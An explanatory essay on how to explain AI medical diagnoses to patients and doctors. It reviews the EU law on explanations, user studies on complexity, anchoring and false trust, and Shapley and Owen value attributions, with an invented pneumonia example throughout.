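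The case depended on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, which entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. An expert appointed by the Vienna court thought this information included the mathematical formula, the value the company had assigned the customer for each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. She also wanted a list of scores from the surrounding year so she could check the company's account.

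The Court of Justice of the European Union held that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. Even if its system is complex, the company has to explain the procedure and principles "actually applied" so that the customer can understand which of her data it used and how. For a credit profile, the national court could accept an explanation of how far different personal data would have changed the result, which is a counterfactual explanation.

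The words "actually applied" rule out an account that is easy to follow but untrue. The content of the explanation also depends on its purpose. The GDPR lets people give their view of an automated decision and contest it, and the court reasoned that they can't do so effectively without understanding the reasons for the decision.

This right covers decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects. It probably doesn't apply to the pneumonia patient if her doctor examines the evidence and makes the diagnosis himself.

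The EU's AI Act gives people a separate right to an explanation, even when the decision isn't fully automated. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86* page, a person can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the decision and of the decision's main elements. The organisation that used the system, not its developer, must provide the explanation. The right applies only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights, and only if other EU law doesn't already provide it. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a paper from the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that the information must allow people to challenge decisions effectively.

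Article 86 covers high-risk systems in all but one category of the Act's Annex III. The annex includes systems for employment, education and access to essential services, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026). Medical devices come under Annex I instead, so Article 86 would probably not cover a diagnostic tool like the pneumonia model.

The EU amended the Act in July 2026. The text from the Council of the European Union (2026) keeps 2 August 2026 as the general date of application but postpones some parts of the Act. Article 86, in Chapter IX, is not among them, so it has applied since August 2026. However, the amendment does postpone Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which include the rules that classify systems as high-risk, to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems. Until then, an organisation could argue that its system does not yet count as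 high-risk, and it is unclear how far a person could rely on the right in practice.

The patient's doctor may owe her an explanation under national medical law or professional rules anyway. The European standard is still a useful model for a coarse explanation because it requires the reasons that actually produced the decision, in a form the reader can use.

### How much to leave out

The judgment rules out the full formula but leaves open how much detail is right. Mishra and Rzeszotarski (2021) provide some experimental evidence on this in *Crowdsourcing and Evaluating Concept-driven Explanations of Machine Learning Models*. They asked online workers for concepts that people would use to describe a dataset, then used those concepts to build explanations of classification models. They varied how finely the concepts divided the data and found that a balance of coarse and fine concepts helped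 people estimate the model's predictions better.

For the patient, "your lungs look abnormal" would be too coarse because it fits many lung problems, and a list of forty image patches with their attributions would be too fine. "A cloudy patch in the lower part of your right lung" is between the two and gives her some idea of what the program responds to. But the result doesn't establish how many concepts an explanation should use, and someone who can predict a model's output may still be unable to tell when it is wrong.

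An earlier study, *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019), measured how much different kinds of complexity hinder readers. The researchers recruited 900 online workers and analysed the results of the 367 who passed the practice questions. Participants used sets of rules to work out which meals or medicines a computer would recommend for imaginary aliens. The researchers chose aliens so that participants could not rely on what they already knew about food or illness.

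The researchers varied the length of the rules, the number of newly defined concepts and how often the same conditions recurred. They measured how long people took to answer correctly:

| Change to the explanation | Effect on response time |
|---|---|
| More newly defined concepts (from 1 to 5) | up to about 20 seconds longer |
| More or longer rules | up to about 10 seconds longer |
| More repetition of the same conditions | a few seconds at most, not statistically significant |

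None of these changes had a significant effect on accuracy, perhaps because participants were told to put accuracy before speed. A hurried or ill reader might make mistakes instead of taking more time.

Giving a new concept a name also slowed people down by about 8 seconds for meals and 13 for medicines, compared with writing out its definition in the rule each time. This is surprising, since using a name shortens the rules. Lage and colleagues suggest that separate definitions may make an explanation harder to scan.

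The patient's text should therefore repeat "cloudy patch" rather than define "consolidation" once and use it from then on. Repeating a familiar phrase may look clumsy to the writer, but it is easy for her to read. The text should still define words she will need elsewhere, such as "pneumonia", which she'll hear from her doctor and see on her prescription.

Participants also found it hard to work out whether a change in the inputs would alter the result. These counterfactual questions took them roughly 9 to 21 seconds longer than predicting the computer's recommendation, and they got more of them wrong. If the answer matters to the patient, the writer should state it instead of leaving her to work it out from the list of reasons. The participants were applying logical rules rather than reading prose, so the times themselves don't apply to a hospital letter.

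Later work found that explanations of image classifiers can also contain too much information. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept Based Explanations*, Ramaswamy (2023) gives an example that explains a prediction of "bedroom" with a weighted combination of 37 visual concepts, and warns that such explanations can overwhelm people. Some of the concepts were also harder for a model to learn than "bedroom".

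### Explanations that persuade whether or not the model is right

A short explanation in plain words can make a wrong decision more convincing, as GPT-4's written reasons did in Chen and colleagues' experiment. The patient is in a weaker position than their participants because she can't read the X-ray herself.

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, studied people in a similar position. They gave each of 125 high school graduates eight problems in mathematics, physics or chemistry from a very difficult Indian engineering entrance exam. Each problem came with an answer from DeepSeek R1, a language model that writes a long intermediate text, called a reasoning trace, before it answers. Four of the answers were right and four were wrong. Participants judged whether each answer was right and earned a 25-cent bonus for each correct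 judgement.

The researchers divided participants into five groups of 25. One group saw only the answers. Each of the others also saw either the full reasoning trace, a summary of it, an argument that the answer was right, or arguments for and against the answer. Other language models wrote the summaries and arguments. The last column shows the rate of false trust, the share of accepted answers that were wrong.

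| Shown with the answer | Correct judgements | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 53.8% | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% |
| Full reasoning trace | 60.4% | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% |
| Summary of the trace | 56.2% | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% |
| Argument for the answer | 58.3% | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% |
| Arguments for and against | 60.4% | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% |

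Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning traces and one-sided arguments increased false trust compared with showing no explanation. Their figures don't support this, since false trust was highest in the group that saw only the answers, a result they attribute to participants' limited knowledge of the subjects. Every kind of explanation also raised the share of correct judgements.

People shown one-sided arguments accepted more of the right answers, but also slightly more of the wrong ones (58.0%, against 54.2% with no explanation). Those shown arguments for and against accepted the fewest wrong answers (46.9%). These differences are small for groups of 25 people making about 200 judgements in total, and could be due to chance.

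False trust also depends on how often the model is wrong. If the model were right nine times out of ten and people accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates as before, false trust without an explanation would fall from 47% to about 9%, even though people would still accept more than half of the wrong answers. A hospital with an accurate model could therefore report a low rate of false trust while most patients who got a wrong diagnosis believed it.

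Explanations raised accuracy only among people who did not already know the answer. Among participants who said they could not solve a problem, 46.7% of judgements were correct with no explanation. This rose to 51.2% with a one-sided argument, 56.7% with arguments for and against, 57.0% with a summary and 58.9% with the full trace. Participants who said they knew the answer immediately were most accurate with no explanation, at 80.0%.

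The gain was largest among people who thought they might solve a problem with more time. Their accuracy rose from 47.4% with no explanation to 64.0% with arguments for and against. It was 61.7% with the full trace but only 51.8% with the summary. These figures are rough because the subgroups are small, but they suggest that shortening an explanation can remove the part that would have revealed a mistake.

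Participants' opinions of the explanations were unreliable. They rated the one-sided argument as helpful for understanding how the AI reached its answer in 83% of cases, more than any other kind, although a different model had written it after the AI had answered. When people found a reasoning trace helpful, they accepted 86.7% of the answers and judged 55.8% correctly, compared with 35.6% and 66.7% when they found it unhelpful. With one-sided arguments and with arguments for and against, however, people judged more accurately when they found the text helpful.

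A confidence score alone doesn't solve the problem. Palod and colleagues cite an earlier study in which confidence scores brought people's trust closer to the model's reliability but didn't make their decisions more accurate, because people couldn't tell right outputs from wrong ones that had the same score.

The pneumonia text is meant to reduce the risk by including the missing symptom that counted against the diagnosis, the program's error rate and a question about other causes of the cloudy patch. The writer should take this counter-evidence from the negative attributions and from what doctors know about the illness. A language model can invent an objection as easily as a justification, and an invented objection could lead a patient with pneumonia to refuse antibiotics.

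## Deciding whether an expert should see the overview first

A writer explaining the pneumonia diagnosis to the doctor has to decide what to present first. In *Explainability of Large Language Models*, the survey that proposed the three levels, Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues (2025) recommend an overview followed by specific evidence. They say this order is the most effective for doctors and could support trust far better than a purely coarse or purely fine explanation, but they cite no study for either claim.

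Their argument has three steps:

1. Clinicians reason from a first impression to specific evidence.
2. An explanation works best when it follows the order in which its reader reasons.
3. An explanation for a doctor should therefore give an overview first and the evidence afterwards.

The argument for showing the overview first is most convincing for a radiologist with a long list of X-rays to read. She has learned from years of practice to take in a whole image and then check the suspicious parts. If the overview mentions the right lower lobe, she knows where to look and gets each detail when she can use it. With an unsorted list of forty image patches, she would have to find the pattern herself. She can also stop reading if the overview answers her question.

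The conclusion also depends on an assumption, unstated in the survey, that reading the model's overview can replace forming one's own first impression.

### What radiologists see at a glance

The first step has good experimental support in radiology. In 1975, Kundel and Nodine showed experienced radiologists X-rays for 200 milliseconds, and the radiologists noticed more than 70% of the abnormalities. A fifth of a second is too short for the eyes to move to a suspicious spot, so the radiologists must have taken in a large part of the image at once.

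A detection rate means little without the rate of false alarms. Bilalić, Grottenthaler and colleagues (2022), in *Spotting lesions in thorax X-rays at a glance*, therefore also give the result as a sensitivity of about 1 on a scale where 0 is guessing. The formula is

d′ = z(H) − z(F),

where H is the share of abnormal images that a person calls abnormal, F is the share of normal images that the person calls abnormal, and z converts each share into a position on the standard normal curve. At a sensitivity of 1, a radiologist who notices 70% of abnormalities also raises a false alarm for about 32% of normal images. The glance is informative, but nobody could base a diagnosis on it.

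According to the global-focal search model, experts compare the whole image with their memory of normal and abnormal images. When they notice a mismatch, they turn the fovea, the small part of the eye that sees fine detail, towards it. Sheridan and Reingold (2017), in *The Holistic Processing Account of Visual Expertise in Medical Image Perception*, explain that experts can repeat this process, returning to the whole image after checking one spot and noticing another mismatch, until they have enough evidence.

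Eye-tracking research fits this description. In *How visual search relates to visual diagnostic performance* (2016), van der Gijp, Ravesloot and colleagues reviewed 22 studies with 526 observers. Experts usually looked at an abnormality on a chest or skeletal X-ray within about three seconds, and novices typically took one and a half to two times as long. But nearly all the studies compared experts and novices at a single point in time, so other differences between the groups could explain part of the result.

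Park, Azer and colleagues (2023), in *Contributions of global and local processing on medical image perception*, looked more closely at the order of the two processes. They recruited 26 people at a radiology congress, half with at least three years' experience reading medical images. Everyone judged 40 mammograms (breast X-rays) twice, first after half a second and then after another two and a half seconds. The researchers fitted a statistical model that separates a general sense of abnormality from the recognition of a specific sign of cancer.

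Experience mainly improved the general sense, and did so at the first look. The experienced group's gains at the second look came mostly from specific signs. This matches the order described in the survey, but the study's design favoured that order because half a second leaves little time to find a small lesion.

Other results suggest that the first impression may contribute little to the search that follows. Sheridan and Reingold describe an experiment in which experts and novices saw a medical image for 250 milliseconds and then searched it through a small window that followed their gaze. The preview didn't make either group more accurate, and in some cases they did worse than without it. Sheridan and Reingold suggest that experts use the wider view throughout a search, not just at the start, and that the window blocked it.

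An experiment by Bilalić and colleagues suggests that experts can also judge a detail without much help from the whole. They showed chest X-rays to 16 radiologists and 18 final-year medical students for 200 or 500 milliseconds. The radiologists detected abnormal images better when the images were upright than upside down. At 200 milliseconds, the students were guessing in both orientations.

In a second task, a cue marked one spot in advance, and participants judged whether it contained a nodule, a small rounded growth. The radiologists again did better than the students, but turning the image upside down no longer affected the results. A doctor whose attention is already on the 2 cm opacity may therefore be able to assess it without reading an overview first.

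The second step of the argument has much less support. The review by van der Gijp and colleagues includes only one randomised experiment on teaching people a way of searching images, and the teaching had no significant effect on their performance. Experts may look at images in a certain order because of what they know. If so, teaching that order to someone else would not pass on the benefit. A radiologist already has the knowledge, but a text in the same order may still not help her.

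The models of the first glance were also developed for single images. A CT or MR scan consists of many cross-sections that the radiologist scrolls through, and van der Gijp and colleagues warn that the models may not apply to these scans.

### Diagnosis by testing hypotheses

Reading an X-ray is only part of a diagnosis. The doctor in the pneumonia case also has a list of symptoms and a written report, and has to decide which of several possible illnesses explains them.

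In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, Miller (2023) describes this as abductive reasoning. A person notices something that needs explaining, thinks of possible causes, looks for evidence that supports or undermines each one, and adopts the best fit until new evidence arrives. Miller draws on research by Klein and colleagues, who found that expert decision-makers used intuition to narrow the possibilities to a few and then examined them one by one. The good ones looked for evidence both for and against each possibility.

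In this account, as in the survey, experts start with something broad and proceed to specifics. Miller defends the intuitive part, citing a gastroenterology study in which intuition produced significantly better diagnoses than deliberate hypothesis testing. But the expert starts with a short list of candidates, while the survey's pneumonia overview offers only one, and the detail below it contains only evidence for pneumonia. A doctor who wants to compare pneumonia with bronchitis or heart failure would have to find the information about those alternatives himself.

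The documents that doctors write for each other don't favour one order either. A radiology report usually reverses the coarse-to-fine order, listing the findings first and then the radiologist's conclusion, under the heading "impression". This may not be the order in which the radiologist reasoned or in which others read the report, and a busy doctor may well turn to the impression first. Similarly, the reader of a coarse-to-fine explanation can skip to the evidence if the page allows it.

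### Whose impression comes first

A radiologist who glances at a patient's X-ray forms her own impression, but if she first reads that a model has found a pneumonia-like pattern, she receives the model's conclusion. The two could affect her later reasoning differently because of anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to the first information one receives or the first judgement one makes.

*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) tested this with 19 veterinary radiologists. Each participant looked at 40 X-rays of dogs and decided which of 33 findings were present. A model gave a confidence score for each finding and flagged those that scored at least 60%. One group saw the scores and flags together with the X-ray. The other group recorded a provisional diagnosis before seeing the scores and flags, and could then change their answers.

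| | AI shown with the X-ray | AI shown after a provisional diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged findings that participants also reported | 71% | 65% |
| The same, for findings that need immediate care | 67% | 65% |
| The same, for other findings | 76% | 65% |
| Accuracy on all findings | 91% | 90% |
| Accuracy on less disputed findings, AI right | 96% | 94% |
| Accuracy on less disputed findings, AI wrong | 62% | 66% |
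| Average time per X-ray | 191 seconds | 189 seconds |

People who saw the AI's output from the start agreed with it more, whether it was right or wrong. The gains when it was right and the losses when it was wrong nearly cancelled out, and the small difference in overall accuracy was not statistically significant. This anchoring almost disappeared for findings that need immediate care, perhaps because participants examined those more carefully. The researchers chose that comparison only after seeing their main results, so it needs to be replicated.

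Asking for a provisional diagnosis anchored participants to their own answers. They changed only 70 of their 10,560 judgements after seeing the AI's output, and kept about 95% of the answers that disagreed with its flags. This hurt their accuracy, because the AI alone was right on 94% of findings, more than either group. Fogliato and colleagues also found that these participants rated the AI as less useful than the other group did, and were less likely to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with it.

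A more recent trial found that doctors can be quite willing to revise a first diagnosis. In *From Tool to Teammate* (2025), Everett, Bunning and colleagues randomly assigned 70 US physicians to consult a customised GPT-4 either before or after answering questions about written cases themselves. Two doctors graded the answers on the likely diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, the final diagnosis and the next steps.

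Physicians who consulted the AI first scored 85% and those who consulted it second scored 82%, which is not a significant difference. Before seeing the AI's answer, the second group had scored 75% with ordinary reference sources. However, the AI-first group did significantly better, by about nine percentage points, on the final diagnosis and next steps combined. The groups identified evidence for and against each diagnosis equally well.

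Among the physicians who answered before consulting the AI, the score for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12 after they consulted it. They may have revised more than the veterinary radiologists because of the form of the advice. The radiologists saw a flag and a number for each finding, while the physicians received a text that compared their answers with the AI's, pointed out disagreements and commented on both sets of answers. This is a guess, because the tasks and models were also very different.

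The trial shows that anchoring on a model isn't always harmful. If the model is usually right and the doctor is right less often, a doctor who stays close to its answer will do better on average. Anchoring is risky when the model is wrong, and an average score doesn't show how doctors handled those cases.

Everett and colleagues also noticed that a physician's answer can influence the AI's. Physicians in the second group pasted their own answers into the system along with the case. The prompt told the AI to analyse the case independently before considering theirs, but the transcripts contained signs that it hadn't. A doctor who wants a second opinion from a language model should therefore leave their own diagnosis out of the first message.

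Both experiments varied when the AI's contribution arrived. Neither varied whether an overview or the detailed evidence came first within that contribution.

### Evidence for and against, without a verdict

Miller proposes leaving out the model's recommendation to avoid anchoring the doctor on it. In this approach, which he calls evaluative AI, the doctor chooses which diagnoses to consider, and the system gives evidence for and against each one. The system may also narrow a long list of diagnoses to a manageable number. A typical explanation instead gives evidence for the model's answer and against the alternatives, so a doctor who favors a different diagnosis gets little help assessing it.

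One way to calculate such evidence is the weight of evidence. For a hypothesis h and a finding e, it is usually defined as

w(h : e) = log [ P(e | h) / P(e | not h) ],

where P(e | h) is the probability of the finding if the hypothesis is true. A positive weight supports the hypothesis and a negative weight counts against it. The weights of separate findings add up, provided that the findings are independent of each other both when the hypothesis is true and when it is false.

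Suppose that 80% of patients with pneumonia have a cloudy area on the X-ray, compared with 10% of other patients. Suppose also that 40% of patients with pneumonia have no shortness of breath, compared with 60% of the others. (All these figures are invented.) The weights are then

- cloudy area: log(0.80 / 0.10) = +2.08
- no shortness of breath: log(0.40 / 0.60) = −0.41

and their sum is +1.67. If 20% of similar patients have pneumonia before anyone considers these two findings, the evidence raises the probability to about 57%. The doctor can see that the X-ray matters far more than the normal breathing. He can also run the same calculation for heart failure, where the same findings would have different weights.

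In *Towards the New XAI*, Le, Miller and colleagues (2024) ran experiments comparing three approaches: showing people evidence for and against each hypothesis, giving them a recommendation, and giving them only an explanation. Participants who saw the evidence made more accurate decisions and relied less on the AI than those in either of the other groups. They also rejected good advice slightly more often than those who received a recommendation. This study is the most direct support for withholding the verdict, but it doesn't settle whether the evidence should follow an overview.

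*Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) extends the approach to medical images. Its web application displays positive and negative evidence for different skin cancer diagnoses, using visual concepts that people can recognise. This shows that such a display is feasible for images, but not that it improves diagnoses.

An overview can leave out the verdict, so the proposal still allows the overview to come first. The pneumonia explanation could open with "The X-ray, fever and cough support a lung infection, and the normal breathing counts slightly against it." The doctor would see a summary of the evidence before the details, without first reading the model's diagnosis. But the sentence could still anchor him, since it mentions only one possible illness. Summarizing the evidence for each of two or three possible illnesses would reduce that problem but take longer to read.

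### The argument from time pressure

Many doctors, however, don't have time to weigh evidence for several diagnoses. A doctor with four minutes per patient may read only the first line of any explanation, so that line should contain the most useful information. This is a better reason to show an overview first than the argument based on clinical reasoning, because it applies even if doctors reason in some other order.

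Miller largely accepts the point. He recommends evaluative AI for decisions of medium or high importance that people make infrequently and have time to explore. He also cites experiments by Buçinca, Gajos and colleagues that tested measures such as making people decide before they saw a recommendation. These measures slightly reduced reliance on wrong advice, but they didn't significantly improve overall performance, and participants liked them least of the options they tried.

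However, forming an opinion first may add less time than one would expect. The veterinary radiologists needed about three minutes per X-ray in both groups. In the trial with physicians, those who answered before consulting the AI took 57 seconds longer per case on average, out of more than ten minutes, which was not a significant difference. When the researchers excluded six participants who hadn't followed the instructions, the difference grew to 92 seconds and became significant. Participants in both studies worked without the interruptions of a hospital ward.

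### What clinicians ask for

Clinicians' stated preferences give some support to showing a summary with further detail available. Barda, Horvat and Hochheiser (2020), in *A qualitative research framework for the design of user-centered displays of explanations*, held three focus groups with 21 nurses and physicians from a children's hospital. The participants discussed five prototype displays for a model that predicts whether a child in intensive care will die in hospital. Each display combined the predicted risk with a chart of SHAP attributions.

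The participants preferred high-level information with details available on demand. For example, they wanted one entry for blood pressure instead of a separate entry for every feature calculated from it. Physicians tended to want displays they could explore and rearrange. Nurses preferred simpler, fixed displays with information they could act on, such as an alert to a change that would justify calling a doctor. A coarse-to-fine explanation written for "clinicians" would suit the physicians in this group better than the nurses.

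Some of the clinicians' requests would add information to the overview that a summary of the model's reasons would leave out. They wanted the baseline risk displayed prominently, because a predicted risk of 40% is more alarming if the usual risk is 2%. They also wanted to know about treatments that could explain a finding. For instance, a low score on a test of consciousness is less worrying in a child under sedation. Barda and colleagues collected opinions about prototypes, so their results can't show whether the preferred design leads to better decisions.

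In the Norwegian case study *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (Sporsem, Finserås and colleagues, 2026), clinicians used an explanation with real patients. For 18 months, the researchers followed the developers of a model that estimates an infant's risk of cerebral palsy, a movement disorder, from a three-minute video. Three specialists saw the model's predictions for nine infants, but only after deciding what to do next for each infant, to limit the effect on treatment.

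The developers had assumed the specialists would want a technical account of the model, but when they asked, the specialists couldn't say what they needed. So the developers showed them only a risk score and waited for questions. The model gave the second infant a risk of 1%, but the specialists were slightly worried. One of them asked to see what in the video had led to the score.

The developers then added a graph with a separate risk estimate for every five seconds of video. For the third infant, whose overall risk was 8%, the graph rose near the end. The specialists replayed that part and noticed a clenched fist, which can be a sign of cerebral palsy but is usually harmless on its own. For the eighth infant, the model gave a risk of 76%, but the specialists had judged it low. One of them watched the video again and did a further assessment. The specialists still saw no clear signs of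 cerebral palsy but decided to monitor the child more closely.

These specialists went from an overview (the overall risk) to specific evidence (a few seconds of video), but only after they had examined the child and reached their own conclusion. The evidence was the original recording rather than a description of it, so they could judge it for themselves.

The graph shows when the estimated risk was high but not which movement raised it, a weakness that the specialists' satisfaction could hide. The specialist who saw the clenched fist said she could now compare what she saw with what the model saw, but the model may have responded to the foot, the lighting or something else in the same five seconds. Sporsem and colleagues offer good evidence about what these specialists found useful, but a study of three specialists and nine infants can't establish that the graph improves diagnosis.

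Radiologists want explanations to use their own concepts. *Exploring Radiologists' Expectations of Explainable Machine Learning Models in Medical Image Analysis* (Ketabi, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 26 radiologists and 20 trainees. When asked what makes a model explainable, 86% of senior radiologists and 70% of trainees chose a focus on relevant image features, and 79% and 65% chose heatmaps. None of the trainees chose standard radiological terms and scoring systems, but 86% of senior radiologists did.

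Most respondents said that if a model contradicted their diagnosis, they would look for more information before deciding. Many said they would study the model's explanation, and senior radiologists often said they would also consult colleagues or the literature. Only three of the 46 said they would not trust the model's diagnosis at all. Respondents were predicting their own behaviour, and there is reason for some caution about those predictions because the veterinary radiologists rarely changed their minds.

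The answers about trust also conflict. Of the 46 respondents, 42 called explainability necessary for trust, yet most said that an unexplained model could still be used in their work if it consistently performed as well as radiologists. Ketabi and colleagues provide a useful list of what to include in an explanation for doctors, but no preferred order.

### What happens when the model is wrong

An explanation that doctors like may not protect them from errors. In *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis* (2026), Wagner and Schlippe compared eight kinds of explanation for chest X-ray diagnoses, including heatmaps, boxes drawn around the suspicious area, written reports, chatbots and combinations of these. They describe their 33 participants as physicians, though 15% were medical students. Participants saw one correct and one incorrect AI diagnosis with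 each kind of explanation.

Participants gave the highest ratings to a box combined with a written report, which scored 4.18 out of 5 for being understandable and 3.88 for practical use. Heatmaps scored 2.73 for being understandable, lower than the 3.24 for no explanation. Across all methods, half of the participants trusted the false diagnoses. Even with the box and report, 32% of the resulting diagnoses were false and another 20% were partly false.

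The box and report resemble the evidence in the pneumonia example, but the participants saw both parts together, so their preference for the combination doesn't show which part should come first. The study is also small, and half of the diagnoses were deliberately wrong, a far higher error rate than a hospital would tolerate.

None of these studies of clinicians compared a group that saw an overview before the evidence with a group that saw the same material in reverse order. The argument from clinical reasoning is therefore based on how experts look at images, and these studies did not test whether experts should read explanations the same way.

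The decision being made is a better basis for choosing the order than the reader's profession. If the X-ray is ambiguous and the patient is stable, the doctor can record a provisional diagnosis before seeing the model's. If the explanation then states where the two diagnoses disagree and gives the evidence for each, the doctor has a reason to reconsider his first answer instead of just defending it. If the model has flagged something urgent, a one-line summary should come first, because a delay could do more harm than anchoring the doctor to the model's diagnosis.

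## Building an explanation that moves from overview to evidence

Medical programs offered explanations at adjustable levels of detail long before neural networks were used to read X-rays. *Customized Explanations Using Causal Knowledge* describes a prototype expert system that Wallis and Shortliffe first published in 1982. An expert system is a program that reasons with rules supplied by human specialists. The prototype's explanations depend on two numbers, one for the user's expertise and one for how much detail the user wants.

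### Choosing which steps to mention

The prototype stores medical concepts and the rules that connect them, such as that excess calcium in the blood increases calcium in the urine. The system's builders give every concept separate scores for complexity and importance. Users rate their own expertise from 1 to 10. The program sets the detail level two points above that rating and adds two more if the user asks for more detail.

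To explain a chain of causes, the program mentions a concept if it meets at least one of these conditions:

- it stands at the beginning or end of the chain
- its complexity is no lower than the expertise level and no higher than the detail level
- its importance is at least two points above the expertise level

The program skips all other concepts and directly joins the ones it keeps. If it skips B in a chain from A to B to C, the user reads that A leads to C.

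Wallis and Shortliffe's example explains how hyperparathyroidism, overactivity of the glands that regulate calcium, causes kidney stones. The table gives their scores and the concepts the program mentions to three users.

| Concept, from cause to effect | Complexity | Importance | Expertise 3 | Expertise 3, more detail | Expertise 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperparathyroidism | 3 | 8 | yes | yes | yes |
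| More cyclic AMP (a signalling molecule in cells) | 9 | 1 | no | no | no |
| More active osteoclasts (cells that break down bone) | 8 | 1 | no | no | yes |
| Bone breakdown | 6 | 3 | no | yes | yes |
| Too much calcium in the blood | 3 | 8 | yes | yes | yes |
| More calcium in the urine | 7 | 4 | no | yes | yes |
| Calcium-based kidney stones | 2 | 3 | no | no | no |
| Kidney stones | 1 | 6 | yes | yes | yes |

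At expertise 3, the program looks for complexity scores from 3 to 5. The user learns only that the overactive glands raise the calcium in the blood, which causes the stones. If the user asks for more detail, the program extends the range to 7 and adds bone breakdown and calcium in the urine.

At expertise 6, the range is 6 to 8, so the osteoclasts appear. Calcium in the blood is now too simple for that range, but it stays in the explanation because its importance is 8, exactly two points above the user's expertise.

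At expertise 7, the explanation would leave it out, along with bone breakdown. The user would read that the overactive glands raise cyclic AMP, which activates osteoclasts, and that this leads to more calcium in the urine and then to stones.

Wallis and Shortliffe's approach leaves out steps that are obvious to an expert. For a lung specialist, it would omit from the pneumonia explanation that infections cause fever. In the three-level scheme, by contrast, a doctor starts with a broad summary and continues to the specifics. Wallis and Shortliffe demonstrate their approach with sample dialogues and don't report a trial with doctors.

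Oddly, the importance condition would give a complete beginner a longer and harder explanation than it would give someone at expertise 3. At expertise 1, a concept needs an importance of only 3, so the program mentions six of the eight concepts, including calcium in the urine, which has a complexity of 7. Anyone who copies the rule may want to check its output at the lowest expertise levels.

A concept's importance also depends on the question, which a single fixed score can't reflect. Wallis and Shortliffe note that biochemical details matter little for understanding hormonal disorders but a great deal for understanding diseases in which the body can't process stored sugar properly.

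When several causes lead to the same result, the prototype comes closer to the coarse-to-fine structure. In one dialogue, a patient has too much calcium in the blood after long bed rest and may have cancer. The program first lists immobility and cancer as the likely causes. If the user asks for more detail, it explains each causal path separately: immobility activates the osteoclasts, and cancer invades the bone.

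The prototype also explains signs of a disease differently from causes. For example, a certain substance in the fluid around a fetus suggests that the fetus's red blood cells are breaking down. The prototype describes how the breakdown releases the substance, then lists other possible sources, such as the mother's blood. The pneumonia doctor needs the same kind of list, because an opacity on an X-ray can have several causes.

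These explanations are shortened versions of the rules the program applies. A neural network has no list of named steps to shorten, so the levels of its explanation must be built from something else.

### Dividing a group's attribution among its members

If the attribution score for a group of inputs splits exactly into scores for its members, an explanation can show the group scores in the overview and the members' scores in the details.

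SHAP attributions are Shapley values, a concept from the theory of cooperative games. One way to calculate them is to give the model its inputs one at a time, record how much each input changes the output, and average the changes over every possible order. Miroshnikov, Kotsiopoulos and colleagues (2021), in *Mutual information-based group explainers with coalition structure for machine learning model explanations*, write this as

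φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where n is the number of inputs, S runs over every selection of inputs that leaves out i, and v(S) is the model's output when it has only the inputs in S.

Owen values use the same idea but only allow orders in which the members of a group arrive one after another. If there are K groups and input i belongs to a group with g members, its Owen value is

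φᵢ = Σ_T Σ_S [ |T|! (K − |T| − 1)! / K! ] · [ |S|! (g − |S| − 1)! / g! ] · [ v(T ∪ S ∪ {i}) − v(T ∪ S) ].

Here T runs over every selection of the other groups, and S over every selection of the other members of i's own group. *Owen-based Semantics and Hierarchy-Aware Explanation (O-Shap)* (Zhou, Xiao and Weng, 2026) gives an equivalent formula with binomial coefficients, but mistakenly prints them in the numerator of the weights instead of the denominator.

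A small invented model shows how the calculation works. It has four inputs in two groups. The symptoms are fever and cough, and the imaging findings are an opacity on the X-ray and the phrase "new infiltrate" in the radiology report. The model estimates the probability of pneumonia as follows:

- With no findings, the estimate is 10%.
- Fever adds 10 percentage points and cough adds 6.
- The opacity, the phrase or both together add 40.
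- Any symptom together with any imaging finding adds 8 more.

A patient with all four findings gets 10 + 10 + 6 + 40 + 8 = 74%. The findings add 64 points, which we first divide between the two groups.

| Order of arrival | Change from symptoms | Change from imaging |
|---|---|---|
| Symptoms, then imaging | 10% to 26%: +16 | 26% to 74%: +48 |
| Imaging, then symptoms | 50% to 74%: +24 | 10% to 50%: +40 |
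| Average | +20 | +44 |

Each group has two members, so the formula compares four situations for every input and gives them equal weight.

| What the model already has | Fever | Cough | Opacity | Phrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | +10 | +6 | +40 | +40 |
| The other member of the group | +10 | +6 | 0 | 0 |
| The whole other group | +18 | +14 | +48 | +48 |
| Everything else | +10 | +6 | 0 | 0 |
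| Average (Owen value) | +12 | +8 | +22 | +22 |

The members' values add up to their group's value (12 + 8 = 20 and 22 + 22 = 44), so a doctor who opens the imaging group will find numbers that sum to the total in the overview. Either the opacity or the phrase would have been enough on its own, so they get equal credit, but deleting just one of them would leave the estimate at 74%.

### Why the overview should start with groups

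Ordinary Shapley values give the same four numbers. According to SHAP's documentation, Owen and Shapley values always agree for linear models, which add up a contribution from each input. This model isn't linear, and the values agree only because the two groups have the same number of members and the extra 8 points depend on each group in the same way.

Suppose the radiologist writes a longer report that mentions the infiltrate in seven phrases, any one of which has the same effect as the opacity. There are now eight imaging inputs, but the patient and the 74% estimate haven't changed.

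| | Original example, both methods | Eight imaging inputs, Owen | Eight imaging inputs, ordinary Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symptoms in total | 20 | 20 | 22.4 |
| Imaging in total | 44 | 44 | 41.6 |
| Fever | 12 | 12 | 13.2 |
| Cough | 8 | 8 | 9.2 |
| Each imaging input | 22 | 5.5 | 5.2 |

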